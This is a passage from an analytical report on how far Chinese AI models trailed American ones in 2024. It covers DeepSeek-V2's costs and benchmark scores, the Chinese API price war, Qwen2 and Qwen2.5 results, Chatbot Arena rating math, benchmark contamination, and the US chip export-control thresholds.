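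They estimated that such a server cost about $15 an hour in China. At full load it would generate 180 million tokens an hour, at about 8 cents per million. DeepSeek charged 28 cents, so it could cover the cost of the server at about 30% of full load. The estimate depends on DeepSeek's own throughput figure and leaves out staff and research costs, but it makes an unsubsidized price plausible.

### How good V2 was

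DeepSeek compared the base versions of V2 and Llama 3 70B, before any training on conversations. The GPT-4 figures below are the ones OpenAI and Alibaba had published for the original March 2023 model, so the test conditions may differ.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V2 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 78.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 78.9 | 81.0 | – |
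| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.2 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 66.6 | 68.6 | – |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 81.7 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| CMMLU (academic subjects in Chinese) | 84.0 | 69.3 | – |

V2's main advantage over Llama 3 70B was in Chinese, where it led by more than 14 points. The two models were close on the other six tests, with Llama slightly ahead on four. Patel and Nishball called V2 "better" than Llama 3 70B and wrote that it won on HumanEval and GSM8K. But in DeepSeek's own results, Llama was ahead on GSM8K in both the base and the chat versions. It would be fairer to say that V2 matched Llama 3 70B outside Chinese with about a fifth of the training compute.

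V2 was further behind GPT-4, especially in programming and general knowledge. The chat version, which DeepSeek trained further on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, did much better in some areas. It scored 81.1% on HumanEval and 53.9% on MATH, above the original GPT-4's published results, but was still 8.6 points lower on MMLU. These mixed results fit Epoch AI's later conclusion that a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

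But the original GPT-4 was no longer the best American model. DeepSeek compared V2 with the newer GPT-4 Turbo on AlignBench, a ten-point test of open-ended answers in Chinese. GPT-4 Turbo scored 8.01 and V2 scored 7.91. V2 was slightly ahead in the language part (8.35 to 8.29) but behind in reasoning (7.45 to 7.73), where Baidu's Ernie 4.0 also beat it. The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model* drew attention to this weakness at the time. Even in Chinese, V2 did not quite match an American model that was already six months old, and the gap was probably wider in English, given V2's results there.

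### Who noticed

The strongest early reaction came from Patel and Nishball. Less than three months after the *New York Times* reported that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American systems, they wrote that DeepSeek "did not copy what Western firms did." They thought V2's technical paper was probably the best of the year for the detail it disclosed, and concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive. Their article was mainly about whether OpenAI could keep its lead over rivals such as Meta and Google, and V2 was one example among several.

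A week after V2's release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) called it "a really good model" in issue 372 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He expected Chinese AI models to become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones. He thought the paper showed that China had many teams capable of real invention despite the export controls. He was especially impressed by how well DeepSeek's engineers could program Nvidia's chips, and joked that the company had hired "inscrutable wizards".

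DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered him in a Chinese interview in July, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang said his staff were not wizards but recent graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students and people a few years into their careers, none of whom had returned from abroad. He said latent attention had begun as one young researcher's idea and that a team had needed months to make it work.

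V2 was strong evidence against the claim that Chinese companies could only copy, because DeepSeek had kept costs down in an original way. It was weaker evidence against the argument of Toner, Xiao and Ding that Chinese companies were following American ones and benefiting from their work, because V2 made it cheaper to reach a level of ability that American companies had already reached.

Liang was more modest about V2 than his American admirers. He said that by American standards it was quite an ordinary innovation, and that people were surprised because it came from a Chinese company. He estimated that the best Chinese developers still needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. He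 also thought Llama's design was two generations behind the frontier in efficiency, so in his view beating Llama was little evidence of how DeepSeek compared with OpenAI. His estimate was partly guesswork, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or how much compute it used.

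## May to July 2024: the price war among Chinese AI companies

DeepSeek offered V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model writes), or about 14 and 28 US cents at the exchange rate of the time. These prices were for businesses that connected their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Within 16 days of V2's release on 6 May 2024, most of China's big internet companies had cut the price of at least one model, in several cases to zero.

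### The sequence of cuts

Zhipu AI moved first, on 11 May according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, or on 13 May according to Chen and Zheng's *Baidu Follows Alibaba’s Steep LLM Price Cut* (2024). On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began selling its main Doubao model for less than DeepSeek charged. Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the prices of nine Qwen models, as Le reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. About four hours later, Baidu made two of its Ernie models free. Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek followed on 22 May, according to Zheng's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024).

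| Date | Company and model | Old price (yuan) | New price (yuan) | New price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 | 0.14 |
| 11 or 13 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | new model | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Max | 120 | 40 | 5.56 |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | 0 | 0 |
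| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | – | 0 | 0 |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark Lite | – | 0 | 0 |

All prices are per million tokens of input. Tencent also took 70% off its larger Hunyuan-Pro.

Some start-ups stayed out of the price war. Kai-Fu Lee announced on 21 May that 01.AI would keep charging 20 yuan ($2.78) for its new Yi-Large model, saying that price wars hurt everyone who takes part. Moonshot AI was trying out a different source of income, letting users tip to get priority at busy times. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told a Beijing conference in June that the company did not "blindly get involved in price wars", according to Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024).

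### Two misleading discounts

ByteDance advertised Doubao Pro as 99.3% cheaper than the industry average. Its price of 0.8 yuan was 99.3% below 120 yuan, which was the top of the market, not the average. Baidu charged that much for Ernie 4.0, as did Alibaba for Qwen-Max before its price cut. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) names Qwen-Max as the comparison. Doubao Pro was only 20% cheaper than DeepSeek-V2.

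Alibaba described Qwen-Long as equivalent to GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the price, Chen (2024) reported in *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest*. That ratio implies a GPT-4 price of about $28 per million tokens, close to the $30 that OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. But in mid-May 2024 OpenAI had released a better model, GPT-4o, for $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (DailyAI, *OpenAI releases “GPT-4o mini,” a high-performance, super-low cost-model*, 2024). Qwen-Long cost about one seventy-second of GPT-4o's input price.

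Alibaba's prices also cast doubt on the claim that Qwen-Long was as good as GPT-4. After the cuts, Qwen-Max, which Disruption Banking described as the equivalent of GPT-4 Turbo, cost 80 times as much as Qwen-Long. Few customers would have paid that much more for Qwen-Max if Qwen-Long had been nearly as good.

### Chinese and American prices compared

The price war looks smaller when the strongest Chinese models are included. In January the Shanghai AI Laboratory had placed Ernie 4.0, GLM-4 and Qwen-Max just below GPT-4 Turbo. In late May, all three cost more than GPT-4o.

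| Model | Input price per million tokens (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Baidu Ernie 4.0 | 16.67 |
| Zhipu GLM-4 | 13.89 |
| Alibaba Qwen-Max, after the cut | 5.56 |
| **OpenAI GPT-4o** | 5.00 |
| iFlytek Spark3.5 Max | 2.92 |
| 01.AI Yi-Large | 2.78 |
| **Meta Llama 3 70B, average of cloud providers** | 0.78 |
| **OpenAI GPT-4o mini, from 18 July** | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.14 |
| ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.11 |

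American models are in bold. The Llama figure comes from *Prices Tumble*, an article on falling prices in both countries.

American prices were falling too. GPT-4o cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, the model it replaced. On 18 July, ten weeks after V2's release, OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reports that the model scored 82.0% on MMLU and 87.2% on HumanEval. The chat version of V2 had scored 77.8% and 81.1%, so OpenAI was now selling a somewhat better model at almost the same input price but about twice the output price.

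### What a price can reveal

A price is the cost of running the model plus a margin, which can be negative. The cost depends on how busy the servers are:

**cost per million tokens = server cost per hour ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)**

Patel and Nishball's estimate of 8 cents per million tokens for V2 assumes full load. At 10% of full load the cost would be 83 cents, so the same model on the same chips can be ten times as expensive to run for a company with few customers.

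A price cut can have at least four causes. Better engineering lets a server produce more tokens from a model of the same quality. A smaller model also produces more tokens per server, but usually of lower quality. A company can sell below cost, hoping to earn the money back later or from another product. Finally, a company with idle servers has already paid for them, so an extra request costs it little more than electricity, and it gains from almost any price, even one far below its average cost.

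Of the possible causes of the price cuts, only better engineering would mean that Chinese developers had become more capable. To tell the causes apart, an outsider needs to know whether a company cut the price of its strong models or its weak ones, whether it made money at the new price, and how many customers it had.

### What was behind each company's cuts

DeepSeek is the clearest case of better engineering explaining low prices. The published design of V2, its best model, shows why it was cheap to run. Llama 3 70B is a useful comparison because it was about as good as V2 except in Chinese, and Meta gave it away, so cloud companies competed on the cost of running it. They charged an average of 95 cents per million tokens of output, over three times DeepSeek's price, and Patel and Nishball wrote that some of them were still losing money on it. The ratio is about what would be expected from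 the designs, since Llama uses over three times as many parameters for each token.

Patel and Nishball calculated that DeepSeek could earn a gross margin of over 70% if its servers were always full. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the actual margin was small. Both claims could be true if the servers were well under half full, or if DeepSeek had costs the calculation left out.

ByteDance's cut is harder to judge. Doubao Pro was its main model, not a lightweight one, and Liang considered ByteDance the first company that had really followed DeepSeek. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he also said that the big companies' models cost much more to run than his, and guessed, as a competitor, that they were burning money on subsidies, a familiar internet tactic. Xiao Fang's *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*, published in January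 2025, cites unnamed sources who said that Doubao still earned more than it cost to run after the cuts. The only figure they gave, a gross margin of 50%, was for a newer model, so it does not show what ByteDance earned in May. The model business as a whole lost money because of research spending.

A subsidy would in any case have cost ByteDance very little. Xiao Fang reports that its models were processing more than 4 trillion tokens a day by late 2024, 33 times as many as at launch, so the launch figure was about 120 billion. At 0.8 yuan per million tokens, that volume would have brought in about $13,000 a day. Even if processing it had cost five times that, ByteDance would have lost about $50,000 a day.

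Alibaba and Baidu had another reason to cut prices. Both sold cloud computing, and a business that builds its software on a company's model may also rent that company's storage and servers. Alibaba's cloud revenue in the latest quarter was 25.6 billion yuan ($3.6 billion), only 3% more than a year earlier, and Wallstreetcn described the cuts as bait for cloud customers. The cuts also came during an older price war over cloud services, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024). State telecom companies added to the pressure. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reports that China Telecom had overtaken Tencent to become the third-largest provider of basic cloud infrastructure.

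Baidu's cheap models were mostly small ones. Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite were lightweight models that customers still had to pay to adapt or deploy, according to *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (Wang and Wang, 2024), an analysis of the price war by CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Baidu said it had cut the running cost of its Ernie models to 1% of the original. If so, it had passed little of the saving on to buyers of Ernie 4.0, which KrASIA still listed at 120 yuan that month. Baidu also had little generative AI revenue to lose. Caixin puts the company's cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024 at 4.7 billion yuan, with 6.9% of it, or about $45 million, from generative AI.

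Zhipu cut the price of only an entry-level model and left GLM-4 at 100 yuan, but it still seems to have suffered from the price war. Its cloud business, which includes API sales, had a gross margin of 28.6% in the first half of 2024 but only 3.4% for the whole year. In the second half, its direct costs must have exceeded its sales by about 12%, before any research spending. The fall coincided with the price war, though free trials and new computing contracts may also have contributed.

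### Efficient producers or interchangeable products

Some observers at the time concluded from the cuts that Chinese companies had become efficient. Patel and Nishball argued this for DeepSeek, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said his company's cuts came from better technology and were "not just a simple price war". Executives of Chinese start-ups also predicted that the price war would help close the gap with the United States, according to *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024).

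01.AI later provided some support for this view. The company had refused to cut prices in May, but in October it launched a new model, Yi-Lightning, at a low price. Lee told TMTPost (2024) that 01.AI was not selling it at a loss. If that is true, at least one more Chinese developer had learned within five months to run a good model cheaply.

The other conclusion was that Chinese companies were selling nearly identical products to very few customers. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Zheng that the models' abilities had converged and that little protected one developer from another. When one company cut prices, he said, the others had to follow. Wang and Wang also thought companies were competing on price because none had a clear technical lead.

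There was good evidence that customers were scarce. In *Kai-Fu Lee‘s latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, an interview published by Geopolitechs, Lee estimated that all Chinese models together had perhaps a few million daily users. He said people soon stopped using the chatbots, partly because so many were similar. Lee was selling a more expensive model and had reason to call his rivals' products alike, but sales figures also suggest that demand was low. The whole Chinese market for language models was worth about 5.3 billion yuan ($740 million) in 2024.

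Lower prices did not quickly bring in businesses either. In an August note for the consultancy Gartner, *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that API prices had fallen by more than 90% but expected very little short-term effect on companies, most of which were still at an early stage of adopting the technology. Demand eventually caught up. Mo and Chen report that Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, while requests rose by 400%.

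Efficiency explains DeepSeek's price and perhaps part of ByteDance's. Competition over weaker models better explains Baidu's and Zhipu's prices and most of Alibaba's headline cut.

Neither explanation is much help in judging how far behind China was. A low price shows that a company can supply a given level of ability cheaply or is willing to lose money on it, but not how long after an American company it reached that level. Chinese models could also be interchangeable with one another and still all be worse than the best American model.

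The price war is slightly better evidence about chips. Companies that gave models away in May 2024 probably had enough computing power to serve their customers. But they had few customers, and the models they gave away were small, so this does not show that they had enough chips to train a frontier model.

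## June to October 2024: Qwen and the scores that approached American models

While Chinese companies were cutting their prices, Alibaba's models were catching up with American ones on the standard tests. Alibaba released Qwen2-72B on 7 June 2024 and Qwen2.5-72B on 19 September. Each has 72 billion parameters, all of them active, like Qwen1.5-72B from February. The main change was the amount of training text, which grew from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 to 7 trillion for Qwen2 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

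By the usual formula, training Qwen2-72B took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10²⁴. The Qwen2.5-72B figure is six times the figure for Qwen1.5-72B and a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

### How Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 scored

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba loosened its quality filter and collected 12 trillion tokens of text. A model trained on all of it was not significantly better than one trained on the best 7 trillion. For Qwen2.5, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used Qwen2 to grade the quality of text and cut back on repetitive material from shopping and social media sites. It added scientific writing, mathematics and program code, some of which earlier Qwen models had generated.

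Anyone could download Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Alibaba (2024) offered Qwen2 for commercial as well as research use. It released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions, but released the 72-billion-parameter version under a separate licence.

In July, between the two releases, Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model. Alibaba gives these scores for the chat versions:

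| Test | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 64.4 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 69.0 | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.2 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (newer programming problems) | 32.2 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
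| LiveBench (questions that change regularly) | 41.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |

Alibaba reported results on 13 tests. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which had more than five times as many parameters, on seven of them and lower on the other six.

The best American models were mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, both closed. On a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.6%. That was one to three points behind GPT-4o, whose May version scored 72.6% and August version 74.7%, and about six behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 78%.

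Alibaba compared the older Qwen2-72B with GPT-4o on its own unpublished questions. Qwen2-72B scored slightly higher in Chinese (69.6 to 68.9) and lower in English (72.9 to 76.1). Alibaba also asked language specialists, one for each of ten other languages, to grade answers from 1 to 5. Qwen2-72B averaged 3.93, GPT-4o 4.09, and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.15. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.16. With one grader per language, small differences mean little, but Qwen2-72B was clearly much closer to GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

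### First place among open models

Hugging Face ran a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024) recall that its staff started it after finding it almost impossible to reproduce the scores that developers published. Developers often gave no code, or chose the test conditions that suited their model best. Hugging Face therefore tested every model on the same questions in the same order.

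Alibaba announced on 11 June that Qwen2 had taken first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Two weeks later Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests because the best models were approaching human scores on them. The new tests covered knowledge, reasoning over long texts, difficult mathematics and following instructions. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article on the change, reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places, but Qwen2-72B was first again. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese LLMs storm Hugging Face's chatbot benchmark leaderboard* reports that Qwen models also took third and tenth place.

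Hugging Face's rankings did not compare Qwen with GPT-4o or Claude. Hugging Face ran the tests on its own computers and left out closed models because a company can change or withdraw them, which would prevent outsiders from repeating the tests. The main American competitor on the list was Llama 3-70B, and the best closed models were well ahead of the best open ones in early 2024. Even the top open model could be far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B* ranks the model on a par with the GPT-4 of March 2023, which was 15 months older.

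The best open models nearly caught up with closed ones that summer. By August 2024, the top closed model led the top open one by only 0.5% on the Chatbot Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the institute's previous report credits open models' progress in 2024 mainly to Meta's Llama 3.1, which became the most capable open model when it was released in July. Alibaba had held that position for about six weeks before then.

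### How the Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The Chatbot Arena includes closed models. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. The visitor can then vote for either answer, rate them equally good or rate both bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so a famous name cannot sway the voter. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes by March 2024 and that these agreed well with experts' judgments.

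The site has used two methods to calculate ratings, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Online Elo, which comes from chess, adjusts both models' ratings after each vote, and by more if the result was a surprise. The Bradley-Terry method looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. Both assume the same relation between ratings and wins. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, and ties are left aside, then

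**expected win rate of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))**

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1,243 and the chat version of Yi-34B 1,110. The difference is 133 points, so

**1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−133 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.465) ≈ 68%**

Visitors would have preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer about two times out of three. In February 2025 the best American model was only 23 points ahead of the best Chinese one, which gives a win rate of 53%.

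Stanford HAI reports the same change as a fall in the American lead from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. These are percentages of the rating, which are hard to interpret because only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the win rates unchanged but reduce the 1.70% to less than 1%. The top American model's expected win rate against the top Chinese model fell from about 65% to 53%, where 50% would mean they were equal.

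### Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning

01.AI, which had launched the closed model Yi-Large in May 2024, used rankings like these to argue that it had nearly caught up. On WildBench, a test that uses questions from real conversations with chatbots, a preview version of Yi-Large came fifth with 1,209 points, one point behind GPT-4 Turbo and 18 behind GPT-4o. The version listed simply as Yi-Large came twelfth, with 1,182.

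01.AI launched Yi-Lightning on 16 October. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, told TMTPost that training had used 2,000 chips for a month and a half and cost over $3 million. He said the model ranked sixth in the world and first in China on the Chatbot Arena, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the May version of GPT-4o.

Two models can hold different ranks because of a very small difference in score. Under the ranking's formula, a model two points ahead of another should win 50.3% of the time. Visitors may also prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out.

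Arena-Hard-Auto, a test by the Arena's organisers, gives some idea of how much style mattered for Yi-Lightning. It consists of 500 difficult questions from the Arena, more than half of them about programming, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers. In the November 2024 results shown by Stanford HAI, Yi-Lightning scored 81.5, ahead of the May version of GPT-4o (79.2) and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.3). In a second ranking, the organisers corrected for style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 82.2 and GPT-4o fell to 69.9, in tenth place. Yi-Lightning dropped out of the top ten, so its lead over GPT-4o had depended on style.

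### Why one gap closed and another did not

Stanford HAI also gives figures for the end of 2024 on the four tests where the American lead had been wide a year earlier. The lead, in percentage points, was:

| Test | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
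| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

MMLU had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and the best score by the end of 2024 was 92.3%, above the human baseline of 89.8%. The answer key is also wrong for some questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

OpenAI's o1 shows how little a better model could still gain on MMLU. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. Its best MMLU score was only 4.3 points higher than GPT-4o's. But o1 scored 77.3% on the hardest GPQA questions, where GPT-4o scored 50.6%, and 74.4% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

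The best score on MMMU was 59.4% at the end of 2023 and 78.2%, by o1, a year later, still below the 82.6% that good human experts scored. If these were the American scores that Stanford used, subtracting the gaps gives 45.9% and 70.1% for the best Chinese models. On those figures, Chinese developers had gained 24 points and American ones 19. The Chinese models had also passed the American score of a year earlier, so at that level they were less than 12 months behind. The gap of 8.1 points remained because American scores were still rising quickly, so even a short lag left Chinese models several points behind. MMMU also requires a model to understand images, which Qwen2.5-72B could not do.

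Both of Stanford's MMLU figures look doubtful. 01.AI had reported 76.3% for Yi-34B in November 2023. An American model would have needed 93.8% to lead it by 17.5 points, which is more than any model had scored even a year later. GPT-4 led Yi-34B by about ten points, so Stanford probably used a weaker Chinese model. At the end of 2024, the best American score was o1's 92.3%. A Chinese model would have needed 92.0% to be 0.3 points behind, but the base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.1%, so Stanford probably left out o1. Chinese models did gain on American ones on MMLU, but by less than the fall in the gap from 17.5 points to 0.3 suggests.

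### Whether Chinese models had learned the tests

Test questions are often on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training text. This is called contamination, and it can make a model look more capable than it is. A developer can also choose training material that closely resembles a well-known test without copying its questions. Some people thought Chinese companies did this more than American ones. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, argued that Chinese models' high scores did not necessarily carry over to real use, according to Index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US*.

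Yang and colleagues tried to remove test questions from Qwen2-72B's training text, then checked for contamination by flagging every question that still shared a run of 13 tokens with that text. They flagged 11% of MMLU, 32% of MATH and 75% of HumanEval. When they recalculated the scores without the flagged questions, the scores rose from 82.3% to 83.2% on MMLU, from 69.0% to 74.6% on MATH and from 86.0% to 87.0% on HumanEval. The scores should have fallen if the model had memorised the flagged questions.

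The MATH result implies that the model solved about 57% of the flagged problems and 75% of the others. Yang and colleagues thought most of the matches were common equations and pieces of code, which would not help much with the answer. Their check is good evidence against simple memorisation, but it would miss reworded or translated questions, as well as practice problems written in the style of a test.

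New or secret questions are a better check. Alibaba's own unpublished English test included Llama 3-70B, which Qwen2-72B had beaten on most public tests. The table gives Qwen2-72B's lead over the Llama model in points:

| Subject | Public test | Lead | Alibaba's unpublished test | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 0.3 | Knowledge | −0.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 18.6 | Mathematics | 2.5 |
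| Programming | HumanEval | 4.3 | Programming | −4.2 |

The mathematics comparison is weak, because both models scored around 80% on the unpublished questions, which may have been easier. The programming result is stronger evidence, because both models scored between 53% and 58%, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher. Llama was ahead, and Alibaba had no reason to write a test that favoured Meta. Yang and colleagues blamed a shortage of English training text and of varied examples in the final stage of training.

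LiveBench gives similar evidence. Its organisers regularly add questions from new sources so that models won't have seen them in training. Alibaba used the version of 31 August 2024, almost three months after Qwen2's release, on which Qwen2-72B scored 41.5 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 46.6. Yet the two models were level on average across six older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming that Alibaba reported for both. Qwen2's public scores probably made it look a few points better than it was.

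Qwen2.5-72B shows less sign of this. It scored 52.3 on the same version of LiveBench, within a point of Llama 3.1 405B, and the two were also close on most older tests. The main exception was MATH, where Qwen led by nine points, but Alibaba had added a lot of mathematics to the training text, which could have improved the model's real ability as well as its score. Qwen2.5's large lead on LiveCodeBench is harder to interpret because the problems dated from May 2023 to September 2024, and many were old enough to have been in its training text.

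American developers had the same fault. OpenAI used GSM8K practice material for GPT-4, and Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant GSM8K contamination in many models. Best of AI's *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard* reports that some newer versions of Llama dropped on the leaderboard when Hugging Face changed its tests, because their developers had trained them too closely on the old ones. Google announced an MMLU score for Gemini Ultra that depended on a special way of asking the questions. Stanford HAI also found that developers' published MMLU scores sometimes differed by as much as five points from those that academic researchers measured.

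Contamination changes the gap between two countries only if it inflates one country's scores more than the other's. The Qwen2 results suggest that its scores were slightly more inflated than Llama's, but they provide no evidence about GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An uncertainty of a few points mattered a great deal once the gaps had fallen to one or two points, though it would hardly have mattered at the end of 2023, when the gap on HumanEval was 31.6 points.

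### The estimates by ITIF and Kai-Fu Lee

In August 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, concluded that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with or even overtook the United States in AI. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* drew on interviews with experts, studies of two Chinese companies, and comparisons of the two countries' research papers, patents, talent and infrastructure. ITIF acknowledged that American models were still better. It recommended more investment in research and faster adoption of AI, and thought trying to hold China back was unlikely to work.

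ITIF's main evidence about the models themselves came from SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test. In April, GPT-4 Turbo led the best Chinese model, Baichuan3, by 79 points to 73. In June, GPT-4o led Qwen2-72B, which tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 81 to 77. ITIF described the gap as "quickly closing".

A fall in the gap from six points to four in two months is too little to support a forecast. The April test included two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and the newer one scored only 77. Measured from that version, the gap was four points in both tests. SuperCLUE also tested the models in Chinese, the language in which one would expect Chinese developers to do best. Alibaba's own results had Qwen2 slightly ahead of GPT-4o in Chinese, but in English it was three points behind. Liu Zhiyuan of the start-up ModelBest, one of the Chinese founders whom ITIF quoted, was more cautious than ITIF and said there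 was still a "significant" gap with top Western models such as GPT-4.

At an investment conference in Beijing in September 2024, Kai-Fu Lee said the best Chinese language models were six to nine months behind American ones and less advanced ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. In April, Joe Tsai of Alibaba had put the gap at two years. Lee told Reuters the following March that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything", according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025).

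Lee explained how he calculated the lag when 01.AI launched Yi-Lightning in October. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May and 01.AI had now passed that version on the Chatbot Arena, so he told TMTPost that his company was five months behind. Unlike Tsai's estimate or ITIF's forecast, this figure is a measurement. But it depends on a popularity ranking, and on Arena-Hard-Auto, Yi-Lightning was ahead of GPT-4o only before the correction for style. The figure also applies only to the May version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had since released a preview of o1, and nobody could yet say how long a Chinese company would need to match it. Lee was also promoting his own product, although he readily admitted that China was behind.

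He did not expect the lag to shrink much further. He said that keeping it at about six months would be a good result, because his company trained its models on 2,000 chips while its American competitors used 100,000.

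## What the chip export controls were thought to be doing in 2024

American policy was one reason for the difference in chip numbers that Lee described. Most AI developers train their models on graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of the best ones to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them to memory and more chipmaking tools on 2 December 2024. In 2024 people disagreed about whether the controls were holding Chinese AI back, partly because the rules still left a good deal unrestricted.

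### A rule with two tests

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it reached two limits at once. One was a limit on calculating speed, which the government later named total processing performance:

**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

The limit was 4,800. The formula includes the number of bits because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second, according to Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*.

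The other limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It was 600 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). This speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another.

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 has a total processing performance of 15,824 and links that run at 900 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered both chips. Nvidia then made two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, which calculated just as fast but had slower links. The H800 was more than three times over the limit on calculating speed, but Nvidia could sell it because its links were under the limit.

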